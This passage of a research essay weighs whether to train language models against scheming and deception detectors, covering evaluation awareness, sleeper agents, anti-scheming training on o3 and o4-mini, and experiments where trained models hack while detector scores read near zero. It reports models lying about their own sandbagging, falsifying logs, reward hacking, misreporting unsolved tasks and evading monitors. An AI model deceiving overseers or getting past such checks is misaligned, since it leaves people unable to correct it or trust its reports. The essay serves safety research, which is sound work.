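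Nanda disagreed at the time and preferred to keep such tools for checking finished models. A model gets no feedback on how its thoughts are represented, so even a very capable deceiver might not know how to hide them, much as a person wouldn't know how to hide a thought from mind-reading aliens. Nanda expected the tools to break if developers trained against them.

The timing claim holds only if a model goes through a crude stage, the detector works during that stage, and the resulting honesty survives the rest of training.

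### Does crude deception come first?

Training changes a policy gradually, so a skilled deceiver is unlikely to appear in one step. Researchers have seen at least one ingredient of deliberate concealment, recognising tests, develop during training. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya retrospectively examined part of o3's capabilities training, which included no alignment tasks. Over that period, the share of responses to separate alignment tests in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

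A crude deceiver has less to learn if it can already recognise a test, and models may have this ability before any fine-tuning. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a simple probe could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations in six open models. In the two Olmo models, where they could examine a checkpoint from each stage of training, the distinction was present before fine-tuning, and the first round of fine-tuning sharpened it. Test questions also differ from ordinary chats in subject and style, so the probe may not have measured awareness alone.

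Even if crude deception does come first, the opposite conclusion could follow. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* agrees that a strong schemer must first be a weak one, and argues that training against the monitor is what turns one into the other. (Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer doesn't share.)

The post offers a way to compare these views by dividing the models that training might produce into three groups: aligned models (share a), weak schemers (share w), which the monitor catches at least sometimes, and strong schemers (share s), which it never catches. If training removes the weak schemers and changes nothing else, the share of strong schemers rises from s to s/(a + s). For example, if a is 60%, w is 30% and s is 10%, the share of strong schemers rises from 10% to about 14%.

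Training can do better than this if it also favours aligned models over strong schemers. Let R be the factor by which it multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. The share of strong schemers then stays the same or falls only if

R ≥ 1 + w/a

In the example, R must be at least 1.5. If 60% of models were weak schemers and 30% were aligned, R would have to be at least 3. The post concludes that the more often a monitor finds scheming across different checkpoints, the more cautious developers should be about training against it.

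Early in training, strong schemers should be very rare. If they make up 0.1% of possible models and weak schemers 30%, removing the weak ones raises the strong share only to 0.14%, which fits the timing claim. But if the penalty turns one weak schemer in ten into a strong one and makes the rest honest, the strong share rises 31-fold, to 3.1%. So the claim holds only if weak schemers almost always become honest, and nobody knows how often they would. The post suggests estimating R by training against some monitors and testing with others whose errors are unrelated. Another commenter doubts that enough such monitors exist.

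### Does the detector work in time?

Crude deception can be hard to recognise, even with full access to a model's reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues at Apollo Research could read o3's hidden chain of thought for about six months. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Hobbhahn describes compressed sentences, words with no clear meaning and a transcript about as long as *Macbeth*. Sometimes the model's action didn't follow from anything it had written. About six people worked full-time for several days to confirm the flagged cases.

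Other cases were obvious. When o3 was asked to judge a transcript in which it had deliberately underperformed, it recognised what it had done, reasoned that nobody was monitoring its thoughts, and gave a false answer. A detector used in training would catch such cases, but it could not rely on the days of careful reading that the less obvious cases needed.

Developers can also use the crude stage without training against it, which avoids rewarding a model for evading the detector. OpenAI is using the reasoning that models still write down to check whether other detection methods work, in case later models stop writing it. Nanda's list includes the similar idea of checking for misalignment early in a run and abandoning the run if it looks bad.

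### Does early honesty last?

Hobbhahn supports early training against scheming in *Why “training against scheming” is hard* (2025). A model that learns early not to scheme should try scheming less often during later reinforcement learning, so there would be less scheming for that training to reward.

The same essay explains how the effect could wear off. For most of the work developers want from a model, training rewards achieving goals, and rules often get in the way. If later training keeps rewarding results without addressing scheming again, it may override the early lesson. Hobbhahn sees a mild version of this in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, which developers had probably trained to be honest, but which sometimes claimed to have solved tasks they hadn't. OpenAI has also seen models reason more about how they are rewarded when capabilities training continued after safety training, though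 it hasn't studied this in depth.

Hobbhahn's remedy is to mix anti-scheming training into every later stage that might encourage scheming. That seems sensible, but it gives up much of the advantage of acting early, because the later rounds would apply pressure to a more capable model.

The best-known evidence that trained behaviour can last comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer while the behaviour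 remained.

Later work has made sleeper agents look less robust. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that simple probes can detect them, and that ordinary training that doesn't target the hidden behaviour can remove it from smaller ones. Behaviour that researchers add with brief fine-tuning may be shallower than behaviour a model develops by itself. Neither result settles whether early honesty lasts. If early lessons persist, a model that learns honesty may keep it, but a model that learns to deceive only when no detector is present may keep doing that too. If they fade easily, early training against a detector has little lasting effect, whether it teaches honesty or concealment.

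### A model with an aim to protect

Suppose training against the detector starts too late, when the model already has an aim its developer would want to remove and knows that developers test and retrain models. Concealment was expected to be at a disadvantage because it takes extra reasoning, is rare at the start, or earns less task reward, but each of these disadvantages is smaller for such a model.

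A model that conceals on purpose can behave well whenever it thinks someone may be checking, so it doesn't need a lie that looks honest. Since the detector is always present in training, the model earns the same reward there as an honest one. It already does most of the reasoning this takes. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario a task presents, such as hidden tests or a grader, "metagaming". It thinks this habit is useful for earning reward in general, so capabilities training would reinforce it even in a model with nothing to hide.

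Once a model often mentions alignment tests, a KL penalty does little to stop training from making it do so every time. If a share p of the model's responses already mention an alignment test, a policy in which every response does so has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the original. At β = 0.1, the penalty for that change is about 0.39 when p is 2%, but only about 0.16 when p is 20.6%. A model that already recognises tests has the part of deliberate concealment that it would otherwise have to learn, though recognising a test isn't the same as deceiving the tester.

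This argument depends on the model having a stable aim, and there is little sign so far that models have one. Hobbhahn says in the talk that current models don't pursue coherent goals across different settings, and OpenAI found no malicious persona in the reasoning of the o3 checkpoint it studied, even when the model misbehaved. In the 2025 essay, Hobbhahn considers this kind of deception the most worrying way anti-scheming training could fail, but thinks developers could build detectors good enough to rule it out in slightly superhuman models.

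### Anti-scheming training on o3 and o4-mini

In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues tested whether training can remove covert behaviour from models that nobody has told to resist. Hobbhahn contrasts this with *Sleeper Agents*, which studied the harder case. Because models don't yet carry out long schemes, Schoen and colleagues counted covert actions, such as lying or withholding important information to achieve a goal in a task of perhaps five to ten steps.

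The researchers used deliberative alignment with up to a page of rules, the main one being not to deceive. For fine-tuning, they kept only responses in which the model behaved well and cited the rules. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on what the model did, not on its reasoning.

In most of the training tasks, the model could succeed only by secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to decline and report the problem. Because a model could pass all of these by refusing everything, the researchers added nearly identical tasks that had an honest solution.

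They then tested the models in 26 different environments, which covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance, reward hacking and other behaviour absent from the training tasks. Hobbhahn's talk gives these results:

| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The count includes only cases where the model's reasoning made its intent plain, so a model that learned to leave out its intent would look better than it was. But Hobbhahn estimates that a less strict count would roughly double every figure, before and after, so the counting method doesn't seem to explain the fall.

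A larger problem is that the result would look the same whether a model had learned not to deceive or had learned to be honest when it recognises a test for deception. After training, both models wrote that they were facing such a test in about 5% of cases, at least double o3's earlier rate.

The researchers tried to measure how much this mattered by editing the models' reasoning. Covert behaviour increased when they removed passages that mentioned a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts. Hobbhahn explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that this suggests the models behave better partly because they think someone is evaluating them. Awareness rose even though the researchers had removed examples that mentioned a test from the fine-tuning data.

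Stated awareness can explain at most about 5 points of the 12.6-point fall if it affected only the responses in which o3 wrote it down, even if all of them would otherwise have been covert. The rest must come from a real change in behaviour or from awareness that the model didn't put into words. Editing the text can't show which, because it removes only what the model wrote.

### Awareness that models don't write down

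Work from 2026 has made unwritten awareness harder to dismiss. OpenAI compared o3 at the end of its capabilities training with the released model, which had also been through alignment training. In two of the tests, metagaming and misbehaviour changed together, but in opposite directions:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
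| Underperforming on a quiz to avoid restrictions | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

OpenAI says the result in the first row could be a genuine fix, or the model could have stopped writing down why it behaves well. It is working on ways to tell the two apart. In a third test, an impossible coding task, alignment training hardly reduced metagaming (62.1% to 58.3%).

Heidari and colleagues compared internal signs of test awareness, as scored by a probe, with written ones. On 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no written sign of test awareness. The probe's scores did not predict which responses contained one. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction in the activations. The models may register a test without mentioning it, or the probe may measure something other than awareness.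 However, pushing activations in the probe's "test" direction made models more likely to write about evaluation, so the direction has some connection with evaluation.

Newer models sometimes write about being tested so often that the results are hard to use. According to Hobbhahn's talk, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 54% of Apollo's cases by the strictest measure and 80% by a looser one. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic publication in which an outside evaluator declined, for this reason, to assess a frontier model's alignment.

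Developers could try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, but Hobbhahn worries that any method might make the awareness less visible without reducing it. When Anthropic suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, so the suppression at least made the test results less flattering. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently, so a lower overall rate of awareness is a poor target.

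### Treating reward hacking and scheming differently

If training against a detector is safest when a model isn't hiding its misbehaviour on purpose, developers could limit such training to those cases. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes roughly this position. It favours training out sloppy work and reward hacking, but says that developers who catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it. It is more open to training when developers can't tell whether a model is scheming.

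One reason is that a few undetected hacks among thousands of programs are a nuisance, whereas one undetected schemer could do great damage. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* defends training against a monitor for failures that are frequent and individually minor, since developers gain little from seeing the same failure repeatedly. The commenter's example is deliberate underperformance, which the anti-scheming study counted as covert behaviour. So even people who want to separate the two categories may disagree about where some behaviour belongs.

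Bronson Schoen objects that the separation fails in practice because both kinds of misbehaviour show up in the same evidence. If developers keep adjusting a model's reasoning to fix ordinary product problems, they may no longer be able to read it when they need proof of scheming. Schoen thinks this is already happening, and that companies assume a technique is harmless until someone shows otherwise. One of Schoen's examples is deliberative alignment, even though the anti-scheming study used that method. The fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment trains directly on reasoning.

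There is weak evidence for this. Schoen saw versions of o3 from before its safety training, and their reasoning had less of the repetitive, meaningless wording that made the released model's reasoning hard to read. Something after that point may have made the reasoning worse, but Schoen accepts that this doesn't prove fine-tuning was responsible. The anti-scheming study could confirm covert intent only because o3 wrote it down, and developers could lose that ability if models' reasoning becomes unreadable.

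*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* replies that fine-tuning on good reasoning is less risky than penalising bad thoughts, and that developers can often judge such differences in risk from the design of the training. It still agrees that developers should keep some detectors out of training. A developer could also penalise sloppy work based only on the finished program, although the penalty could still spill over into the reasoning.

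We don't yet know whether training against reward hacking helps with anything more serious, but researchers could test this now. Redwood Research proposes taking a model that sometimes hacks, training it against varying numbers of examples, and measuring how much it hacks on different tasks. The project would also check whether the model's reasoning shows less desire to cheat or more concern about getting caught. If removing reward hacking in general takes many examples, Redwood thinks developers shouldn't expect to train away scheming using the few cases they are likely to catch.

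## What a passing score shows after training

A developer who catches a model misbehaving can train it against the detector that caught it, or discard the model and train another. Either way, the developer can end up with a model that passes, but passing may be much better evidence of good behaviour in one case than in the other. Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, made this point in 2025 with an example that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises.

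In the example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an AI, and 10% of them produce an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, 9 are aligned and pass, 1 is aligned and fails, 9 are misaligned and pass, and 81 are misaligned and fail.

If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% without the test. This takes five or six attempts on average. If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing, training changes the 82 failing models until they pass. MacDermott expects them to change no more than they have to, so the 81 misaligned ones would stay misaligned. All 100 models would then pass and 10 would be aligned, the same number as without a test.

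The second result follows from MacDermott's assumption that any misaligned model that fails has weights very similar to those of a misaligned model that passes. If the penalty made more than 40 of the 81 models aligned, it would do better than discarding. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector seems to have had a similar effect at high recall, but not at low recall.

Discarding models that get caught also relies on an assumption. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* points out that restarting training after every detection removes the schemers a monitor can catch without favouring any other models, as long as the attempts are independent. They may not be, because the same researchers come up with all the alignment ideas and train on much the same data. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first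 attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is evidence that none of the ideas works, so the chance falls to 10% for a model that passes at the second attempt and about 1% at the third. A developer who keeps going until a model passes gets an aligned one 10% of the time, the same as with the penalty.

### When training on the test is better

A published reply to MacDermott sets the problem out in odds:

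odds of alignment after a pass = (aligned pass rate / misaligned pass rate) × odds of alignment before the test

In MacDermott's example the first factor is 90%/10% = 9 and the second is 1/9, which gives even odds. Training on the test usually lowers the first factor, because misaligned models learn to pass. It may also raise the second, because some models that would have been misaligned become aligned. Whether the training was worth doing depends on the product of the two factors. The table uses invented figures to show one case where it was worth doing and one where it wasn't.

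| | Test kept out of training | Training mostly fixes | Training mostly hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that are aligned | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Aligned models that pass | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Misaligned models that pass | 10% | 95% | 100% |
| Chance that a passing model is aligned | 50% | 61% | 30% |

In the middle case, the test has become almost worthless, but the developer is better off than with a good test and bad models. In the last case, training has tripled the share of aligned models, but the developer is still worse off.

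If a more accurate test passed 99% of aligned models and 1% of misaligned ones, discarding the models that failed would give each remaining model a 92% chance of being aligned. Training on the test would make it useless, so the training would have to raise the base rate of alignment above 92% to be the better choice. More is lost when a more accurate test becomes useless, but training on such a test is also more likely to produce aligned models.

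The reply also argues that few developers could afford to throw away five frontier training runs, so it would be better to run the test on cheaper trial models and drop the ideas that turn out to be bad.

The first factor can fall below 1, in which case a pass makes honesty less likely. This could happen in practice, because in *The Obfuscation Atlas* policies that had learned to get hacks past the probe often scored as less deceptive than honest ones. If 90% of such policies and 60% of honest ones scored below the passing threshold, a pass would cut the odds of honesty by a third.

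### Selection by developers

Discarding models that fail is a weak form of selection. With an 18% pass rate, choosing the first model that passes transmits about 2.5 bits about the test. MacDermott accepts that developers can overfit to a test they only use for checking, but thinks this happens far less in practice than when they train against it.

The effect of selecting models by their evaluation scores may add up when a whole industry does it for years. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) notes that developers promote models that do well on published evaluations and build the next generation to do better, and calls this pressure "functionally identical to RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). That seems too strong, because each choice of model carries so few bits of information, but the pressure is in the same direction.

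Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated the slow version, in which models are selected by a test but never trained on it. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a separate true value. Models with higher scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation. In one version the beliefs come in three groups: good ones that score well, harmful ones that score equally well, and neutral ones that score lower. When the harmful beliefs made up 10% of the beliefs at the start, they made up about 32% of those that survived. Selection had removed low-scoring beliefs but could not separate the harmful ones from the good ones, because their scores were the same.

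The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the final one appears to count any belief with a good score and a negative value, including some from the neutral group. The result also follows fairly directly from giving good and harmful beliefs equal scores. More surprisingly, in the simplest version of the simulation, stronger selection made the population settle faster but hardly changed where it settled. Where it settled depended instead on how closely the test score tracked true value. In the most elaborate version, deception fell significantly without a loss of test performance only when the evaluator improved over time, the test kept changing, and new beliefs kept entering the population.

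### The same score, very different behaviour

An experiment by Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, shows most clearly how little a low score can reveal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the coding task from *The Obfuscation Atlas* in nine runs with a detector in the reward, using three detectors with three random seeds each, and in one run with no detector.

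Two of the detectors estimate how early in its reasoning the model settles on its final answer. A hardcoded answer is available from the start, whereas a real solution usually takes some working out, so settling early suggests hardcoding. One detector checks at five points in the reasoning and the other at a single point. At the end of training, Zhou and Tao scored 128 responses from each run and also ran the programs on tests the model hadn't seen.

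| Detector | Seed | Median detector score | Hacks | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five points | 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five points | 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One point | 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| One point | 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One point | 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

All six runs have the lowest possible median score. Runs with the same detector differ only in their seed, yet three of the six models hack in 9–16% of responses and the other three in 88–94%. Both kinds of model pass every time, so the first factor in the odds formula is 1 and a pass provides no evidence. The average score is no more informative. For the single-point detector, it was 0.02 in the run that hacked most and 0.13 and 0.15 in the other two.

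The detector did respond to hacking before models were trained against it. By the five-point measure, the run without a detector had a median score of 1, the maximum, and a hack rate of 98%. The penalty therefore seems to have lowered the score in every run, and the score then stopped tracking the behaviour. In the runs with heavy hacking, the models still cheated, but in a way the detector missed.

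The third detector was a probe. In its three runs, the model hacked in 95–97% of responses, with probe scores of about one in a billion. These low scores came from a fault in the set-up rather than from the model learning to evade the probe. Zhou and Tao had validated the probe on activations from the end of the program, but during training the software read it at a later position, after an added question about whether the model had answered truthfully. At that position, the score was already at its floor at the first recorded step, before the model could have learned anything. The probe therefore put almost no pressure on the model, and these are effectively three more runs without a detector. A developer could catch this fault in advance by running known hacks through the exact set-up that training will use.

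Three seeds per detector are enough to show that both outcomes occur, but not how often. They are also too few to rank the detectors, since even a three-to-none split would have a one-in-ten chance of being luck. The conditions also favoured failure. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001, in the range where *The Obfuscation Atlas* found evasion common. All the detectors started out mediocre, with AUCs between 0.73 and 0.78. The detector penalty applied only to responses that scored above their group's average, so it always pushed the score down, which made a reading near zero easy to reach.

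The better runs may also have benefited from when training ended. Training lasted 120 steps, and one of the bad runs started hacking only at about step 96. Zhou and Tao don't describe the other three as controlled, because those models still hacked. A stronger detector and a heavier KL penalty might well have made the scores more meaningful, but the developer couldn't have known that from the score alone.

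### Held-out detectors and shared blind spots

Only the hidden tests separated the good runs from the bad ones, and they could do so because they were not used in training. Daniel Kokotajlo says developers should train on any proxy only if they keep some test that shows what a model is really thinking, and do not train on that test or on "anything remotely similar to it".

The second half of the condition is harder to meet. Suppose a training detector and a held-out detector each miss 10% of hacks, and a developer trains a model against the first until every remaining hack gets past it. If the detectors' misses are unrelated, the held-out detector still catches 90% of the remaining hacks. If it also misses half of the hacks that the training detector misses, it catches only 50% of them, although its recall on ordinary hacks is still 90%. The developer therefore needs to measure the held-out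 detector's recall on hacks that the training detector misses, but a standard validation set contains few of those.

Training can also damage a held-out detector that had no such blind spot at the start. In *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a team at Aether Research measured this by training Qwen3-8B a few dozen times on the same coding task, each time with one detector in the reward and the others held out. The six detectors were two probes and two language models, one weak and one strong, with each language model used once on the output alone and once on the output and reasoning together. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so only changes in the text could affect their scores.

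The team distinguishes two kinds of failure. Training has evaded a detector if the average hack now gets a lower score. It has degraded the detector if hacks and honest programs have become harder to tell apart, which they measure as

d′ = (average score of hacks − average score of honest programs) / standard deviation of the scores

A model can evade a detector without degrading it, so that hacks score below the threshold but still score higher than honest programs. If hacks used to score 0.9 and honest programs 0.3, and they now score 0.5 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.6 catches almost nothing, but a threshold of 0.3 would still separate the two groups well. In these experiments, evasion spread from one detector to another more readily than degradation did. The team infers that held-out detectors may remain useful if developers reset the thresholds after training, which requires some labelled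 examples from the trained model.

Training against one detector sometimes made others worse at recognising hacks. Training against a probe degraded the language-model monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe, and training against the weak monitors degraded the probes. But training against the strong monitor left most of the other detectors better at recognising hacks. Models seldom got past the strong monitor. When they slightly lowered the suspicion scores it gave their hacks, the weak monitors' scores fell at least as much.

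In one run that trained against a weak monitor, d′ for a strong held-out monitor fell from 3.75 to 1.25, equivalent to AUC falling from 0.996 to 0.81. The strong monitor still gave hacks high suspicion scores, but it had begun to give honest programs higher scores too. Both probes lost all ability to tell hacks from honest programs for the same reason. This is the safer way for a detector to fail, because a developer who consulted it would have seen many false alarms instead of being falsely reassured.

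These results come from one model and one task, and many of the estimates have wide error bars. The team says it could not have predicted whether training against monitors would help or harm probes. The experiments are therefore better evidence that spillover happens than a guide to which pairs of detectors are safe. But they are evidence against assuming that a probe is independent of a text monitor just because the probe reads activations instead of words.

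The detectors that degraded mostly did so gradually, so a developer who checks several times during a run is more likely to notice. But acting on those checks is again a form of selection. Developers can also spoil a held-out test by accident. Redwood Research warns that training on staged temptations, or on examples that resemble them, may teach a model to recognise evaluations, which would make evaluations built in the same style misleading.

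### Frozen and retrained probes

If the detector is a probe, the developer can easily get a new one by fitting another probe after training. Nanda expects this to work if the developer trained against a frozen probe, because the model only had to evade one direction in its activations. Nanda worries that if the developer refits the probe during training, say every hundred steps, each refit may remove another representation that a probe could read.

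A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* finds this inconsistent. Training against a probe can improve the behaviour, move the representation to where a new probe can find it, or move it to where no probe can. The commenter argues that someone willing to take that risk once should be willing to take it again after the second outcome, since a representation that remained detectable the first time will probably remain so the next. Nanda replies that repeated training puts far more pressure on the representation's readability by probes.

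Both can be right about the odds of a single round. If each round has a 5% chance of putting the representation out of the detector's reach, the risk is the same every round, but the chance that it has happened by the end of 20 rounds is 64%. They then disagree about whether the risk per round is 5% or close to zero.

The results so far suggest that the risk is low, at least for short runs. A new probe still worked at the end of the study from Zurich and Tübingen, and refitting made little difference in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. But neither study used a model or a training run close to frontier scale. A new probe also needs labelled examples, so it is easier to use one to confirm suspected misbehaviour than to discover misbehaviour nobody suspected.

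### Direct tests of behaviour

Where possible, testing what the model does avoids most of these problems, because a hidden test doesn't depend on how a hack looks or how the model represents it. But Zhou and Tao had only two hidden tests per problem, so a thorough enough hack could still count as honest. Also, if a developer checks 128 programs and finds no hacks, the true rate of hacks could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence.

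More samples don't help reveal misbehaviour in a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Direct tests are therefore most reliable for reward hacking, where the developer can build a check that the model never sees, and least reliable for scheming.

General measures can also miss some harms. After accidentally grading written reasoning, OpenAI found that a grader that could see the reasoning agreed with one that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't see it, with slightly different prompts, agreed with each other. Redwood Research points out that those two graders could plausibly disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison would miss a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning.

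### The burden of proof

Evidence after training is often this ambiguous, so it matters what developers assume when clear evidence is missing. Bronson Schoen thinks companies currently adopt any technique that helps with capabilities or deployment unless somebody has already shown that it causes obfuscation, which Schoen calls an "inverted burden of proof". Schoen gives the example of written reasoning. Anthropic at first optimised it, and OpenAI had to write a paper to make the case that this teaches models to hide things. Schoen fears that a method will appear to solve reward hacking by training on internals when nobody has a held-out detector they trust to confirm it.

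Nanda doubts that the missing evidence would be hard to get. Outsiders could show obfuscation fairly easily even if a company never checked its own method, and Nanda would probably give the project to a junior researcher. But Nanda thinks critics would need to show more than obfuscation. They would have to show either that the method fails at its purpose and has only broken the evaluations, or that the tools it breaks were useful and important. Written reasoning met that second standard because anyone can read it and it plainly helps. Nanda thinks that tools based on model internals haven't yet met it, apart from probes that catch misuse.

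Nanda and Schoen disagree partly because they are discussing different activities. Nanda is defending research on small models and doesn't claim that anyone should use these methods in frontier training now, while Schoen is worried about what companies will do with the results. The case for doing this research is strong, because nearly everything known about when concealment occurs comes from experiments that deliberately trained models against detectors.

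For deployment, the burden of proof belongs with the developer. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* points out that companies have an incentive to report success whether or not they have achieved it, and that training against the most obvious detector makes a false report harder to refute. Outsiders can't be expected to supply evidence that the training may have destroyed. Nanda's reply works only if outsiders can repeat the experiment at a comparable scale, and they can't do that for a frontier model.

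Redwood Research judged OpenAI's investigation by three standards and reached a different verdict under each. If readers assume that whatever OpenAI left out supports its conclusion, the analysis looks very reasonable. If they go only by the evidence OpenAI presented, it looks somewhat weaker. If they assume that OpenAI chose what to report in order to reassure them, it isn't convincing at all. OpenAI narrowed the gap between these verdicts by adding answers to the reviewers' main questions before publication. One figure Redwood still wanted was the average difference between the rewards from graders that saw the reasoning and graders that didn't, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This would measure how much pressure the reasoning had been under.
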